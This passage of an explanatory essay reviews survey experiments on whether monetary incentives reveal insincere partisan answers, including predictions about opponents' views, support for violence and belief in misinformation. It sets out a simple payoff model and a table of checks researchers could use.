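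In a summary of the study, *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others*, Carlson and Hill say that participants with a financial incentive were more accurate and learned more from the facts, but that the difference was "not dramatic". Participants were fairly accurate anyway, overestimating support for Trump by 2.3 percentage points on average. Their estimates were biased towards their own candidate, by 3.5 points among Clinton voters and 8.6 points among Trump voters, but these opposite biases partly cancelled out in the average.

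These biases may come from party loyalty, but they could also be an honest consensus effect, since people tend to know others who vote as they do. An overall gain in accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right, because payment could also improve predictions by making people read the facts more carefully. To test for loyalty, a researcher would have to check whether payment shrinks the biases of 3.5 and 8.6.

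The task also gave loyal participants little room to distort their answers. Learning a voter's party moved predictions about 30 points towards the truth, and learning what the voter thought was the country's most important problem moved them about 20 points. A Republican who knows that the voter is also a Republican would look foolish if he ignored that in his prediction. Questions about an entire party don't provide such facts, and people make far larger errors on them.

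### Support for violence and other beliefs about opponents

Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) argue in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* that Americans support violence against the other party partly because they greatly overestimate how much the other party supports violence against them. More in Common's *From Our Archives* reports, for example, that only 3.5 percent of Democrats and 2.4 percent of Republicans supported someone who had thrown rocks at an opposing protester, but roughly four in ten people in each party believed that members of the other party would support such a person.

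More in Common calls this an exaggeration of more than tenfold. As worded, however, the comparison is between different quantities, the share of Democrats who supported the attack (3.5 percent) and the share of Republicans who thought that Democrats would support it (four in ten). A Republican who thinks that some Democrats would support it could agree with that statement and still estimate their share at 3 percent.

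Estimates of rare views also tend to be too high for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The average can rise to several times the true share if even a minority of respondents carelessly answer 50 percent. A prize that made those respondents think would lower the average sharply, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that partisans had been deliberately misrepresenting their opponents, when they had only been inattentive. Carelessness may also have inflated the estimates in a survey cited in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, in which people guessed that 38 percent of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, compared with a true figure of 2.2 percent.

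Carelessness can't explain every error about opponents. *Why partisans feel hated* compares how much members of each party like the other party with how much the other party thinks they do. The average rating was low, at about 18 or 19 on a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, but most respondents guessed even lower. Careless guesses would have drifted towards the middle of the scale and been too high.

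Even errors that look large may not reflect firm beliefs. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, found in panel data on 9,810 people that perceptions of the other party vary greatly over time. They conclude that people hold these perceptions only weakly, and that for many people the ordinary variation in a month would be much larger than the effect of any correction. In their experiments with 2,846 people, changing what Americans believed about the other party had no consistent effect on support for violence, which conflicts with the result of Mernyk and colleagues.

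People's answers can be unstable because they change their minds, have no view until someone asks, or answer carelessly. To help tell these apart, a researcher could ask the same people twice, a month apart, and offer a random half of them a prize both times. If the paid answers are much more stable than the unpaid ones, carelessness probably caused much of the variation. If they vary just as much, many respondents may have no settled belief to report.

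### A direct test on predictions about opponents

*Monetary Incentive Effects on Partisan Disbelief* (Kasuya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this section's question. The researchers registered the experiment in February 2026, with a planned sample of 1,500 Americans. Respondents judge whether simple factual statements are true, then predict how often Republicans, Democrats and people with no party judge them correctly. A randomly chosen half can win a $1 bonus, and their chance of winning is higher when their predictions are more accurate. The main measure is how much more accurate respondents think their own party is than the other party.

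The registry entry was written before the survey, so it contains predictions but no results. Kasuya and colleagues expect supporters of both parties to rate their own side as more accurate, with or without payment, and expect payment to make no significant difference. If 70 percent of the sample supports a party, each half will include about 525 partisans, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations. A null result would therefore be good evidence against a moderate effect.

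If payment did not change the predictions, that would be weaker evidence that the beliefs are sincere, because the stakes are small. Each person makes 18 predictions, one for each of three groups on six partisan statements. If the computer picks one prediction for payment, and the chance of winning falls by 1 percentage point for each point of error, making one prediction 10 points too favourable to one's own party costs about half a cent on average.

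The design does have two strengths. People with no party answer the same questions, so the researchers can see which errors have nothing to do with loyalty. Respondents also predict the scores of college graduates and non-graduates, which shows whether payment changes their beliefs about groups in general.

A similar study, summarised by the Berlin School of Economics, used only statements that 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans had judged equally well, so the researchers could treat any average gap between participants' estimates of each side's credibility as an error. Participants still showed a strong partisan bias in these estimates.

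### What a shrinking gap means

When payment narrows the gap between two parties' answers, one possible explanation is that the part of the gap that disappeared was insincere. Bullock and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and compare partisans with sports fans who insist that their team's players are the best. *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a blog post about their study, offers another explanation. Without payment, partisans may answer sincerely but lazily, then hold themselves to a higher standard when a mistake costs money.

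Whether people were lying or being lazy affects what a researcher can conclude about life outside the survey. People who lied already held the more accurate belief and may vote on it, while those who were lazy may make no more effort when they vote, since nobody offers them $2 for being right about the economy. Prior and colleagues allow for both possibilities, noting that a respondent motivated to be accurate may report an awkward fact she remembers, or may distrust the easy inference that the economy must be bad because the other party is in power. They add that she may even overcorrect and give an answer that is too unflattering to her own side.

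Response times give some indication of whether a prize makes respondents try harder or just stop lying, once the researcher has allowed for the time it takes to read the longer instructions. Respondents who try harder should take longer, while those who only stop lying could answer just as quickly, unless they need time to decide whether the money is worth it.

### What a surviving gap means

A gap that survives payment is no easier to interpret. Bullock and colleagues show why with a simple model of a question with two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Let *p* be the chance she gives to the flattering answer being true, *I* the value of the prize, and *c* the pleasure she gets from cheering for her party. All values are measured against the satisfaction of giving a true answer, which counts as 1. She gives the flattering answer if

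*c* ≥ (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*)

If she thinks the flattering answer has a 30 percent chance of being true, she will give it without a prize only if *c* is at least 0.4. A prize worth 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so payment stops the milder partisans from cheering. But if she has no idea which answer is true, *p* is 0.5 and the threshold is zero however large the prize is, because both answers are equally likely to win. She may as well pick the one she likes. This is why paying for "don't know" reduced the gap further.

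The same thing can happen when people predict a percentage. Suppose a Democrat thinks that between 20 and 60 percent of Republicans hold some unpleasant view, with every share in that range equally likely. If she wins a prize for an answer within 5 points of the truth, any answer from 25 to 55 gives her the same 25 percent chance of winning. She can say 55 to make Republicans look bad without reducing that chance. Under a squared penalty, her best answer would be 40, and saying 55 would lower her expected payment, though perhaps not by much.

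Unfamiliar claims are a useful test because respondents know least about them. In three experiments described in Linköping University's *Sincerely misled how conservatives and liberals believe online misinformation*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt asked liberals and conservatives to judge political messages they had not seen before, and offered them up to $1.50 per message. Between 66 and 78 percent of the partisan difference remained when participants were paid, compared with less than half in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues.

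Stein and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difference is sincere. When people can't check a claim, they judge it by how well it fits their view of the world, and they believe the result. The size of the prize supports this conclusion. If a correct judgement earns the full $1.50, someone who thinks a message is 70 percent likely to be true loses 60 cents on average by calling it false, which is a lot to give up just to show support for their side in an anonymous survey.

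However, someone who thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true loses nothing by answering insincerely. According to the model, payment should therefore fail to prevent insincere answers about unfamiliar claims, so the remaining difference can't by itself prove sincerity. Participants were also surprisingly confident in their judgements, which suggests that many were not simply choosing between two answers they thought equally likely. Paying people to state honestly how sure they are would strengthen this evidence.

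Predictions about an opposing party are probably more like these unfamiliar claims than like questions about unemployment. Few people know how the other side would answer a survey, so most have to infer it from what they think of that side. A prize would therefore probably remove less of the partisan gap than it did in the studies of economic facts, even if respondents take the prize seriously.

| What happens with payment | Possible reason | How to check |
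|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks | Respondents had been cheering or making excuses | See whether people with nothing to defend change their answers less |
| The gap shrinks | Respondents had been careless | See whether payment also improves answers about neutral groups |
| The gap shrinks | The payment rule pulls answers to the middle | Ask about a group whose true share is near 0 or 100 percent |
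| The gap survives | Respondents believe what they say | See whether they act on the belief in a later decision |
| The gap survives | Respondents are too unsure for honesty to pay | Reward them for saying how sure they are |
| The gap survives | The prize is too small | Offer different prizes to randomly chosen groups |

The last check is to vary the size of the prize, which is simple but expensive. Suppose that partisans' predictions about the two parties differ by 20 points without a prize, by 12 points with a $1 prize and by 11 points with a $10 prize. Since the larger prize made almost no further difference, the remaining 11 points probably don't arise because the prize was too small. If the gap instead falls to 18 points with a $1 prize and 9 points with a $10 prize, a researcher who had offered only $1 would have mistaken answers given to support a party for sincere beliefs.
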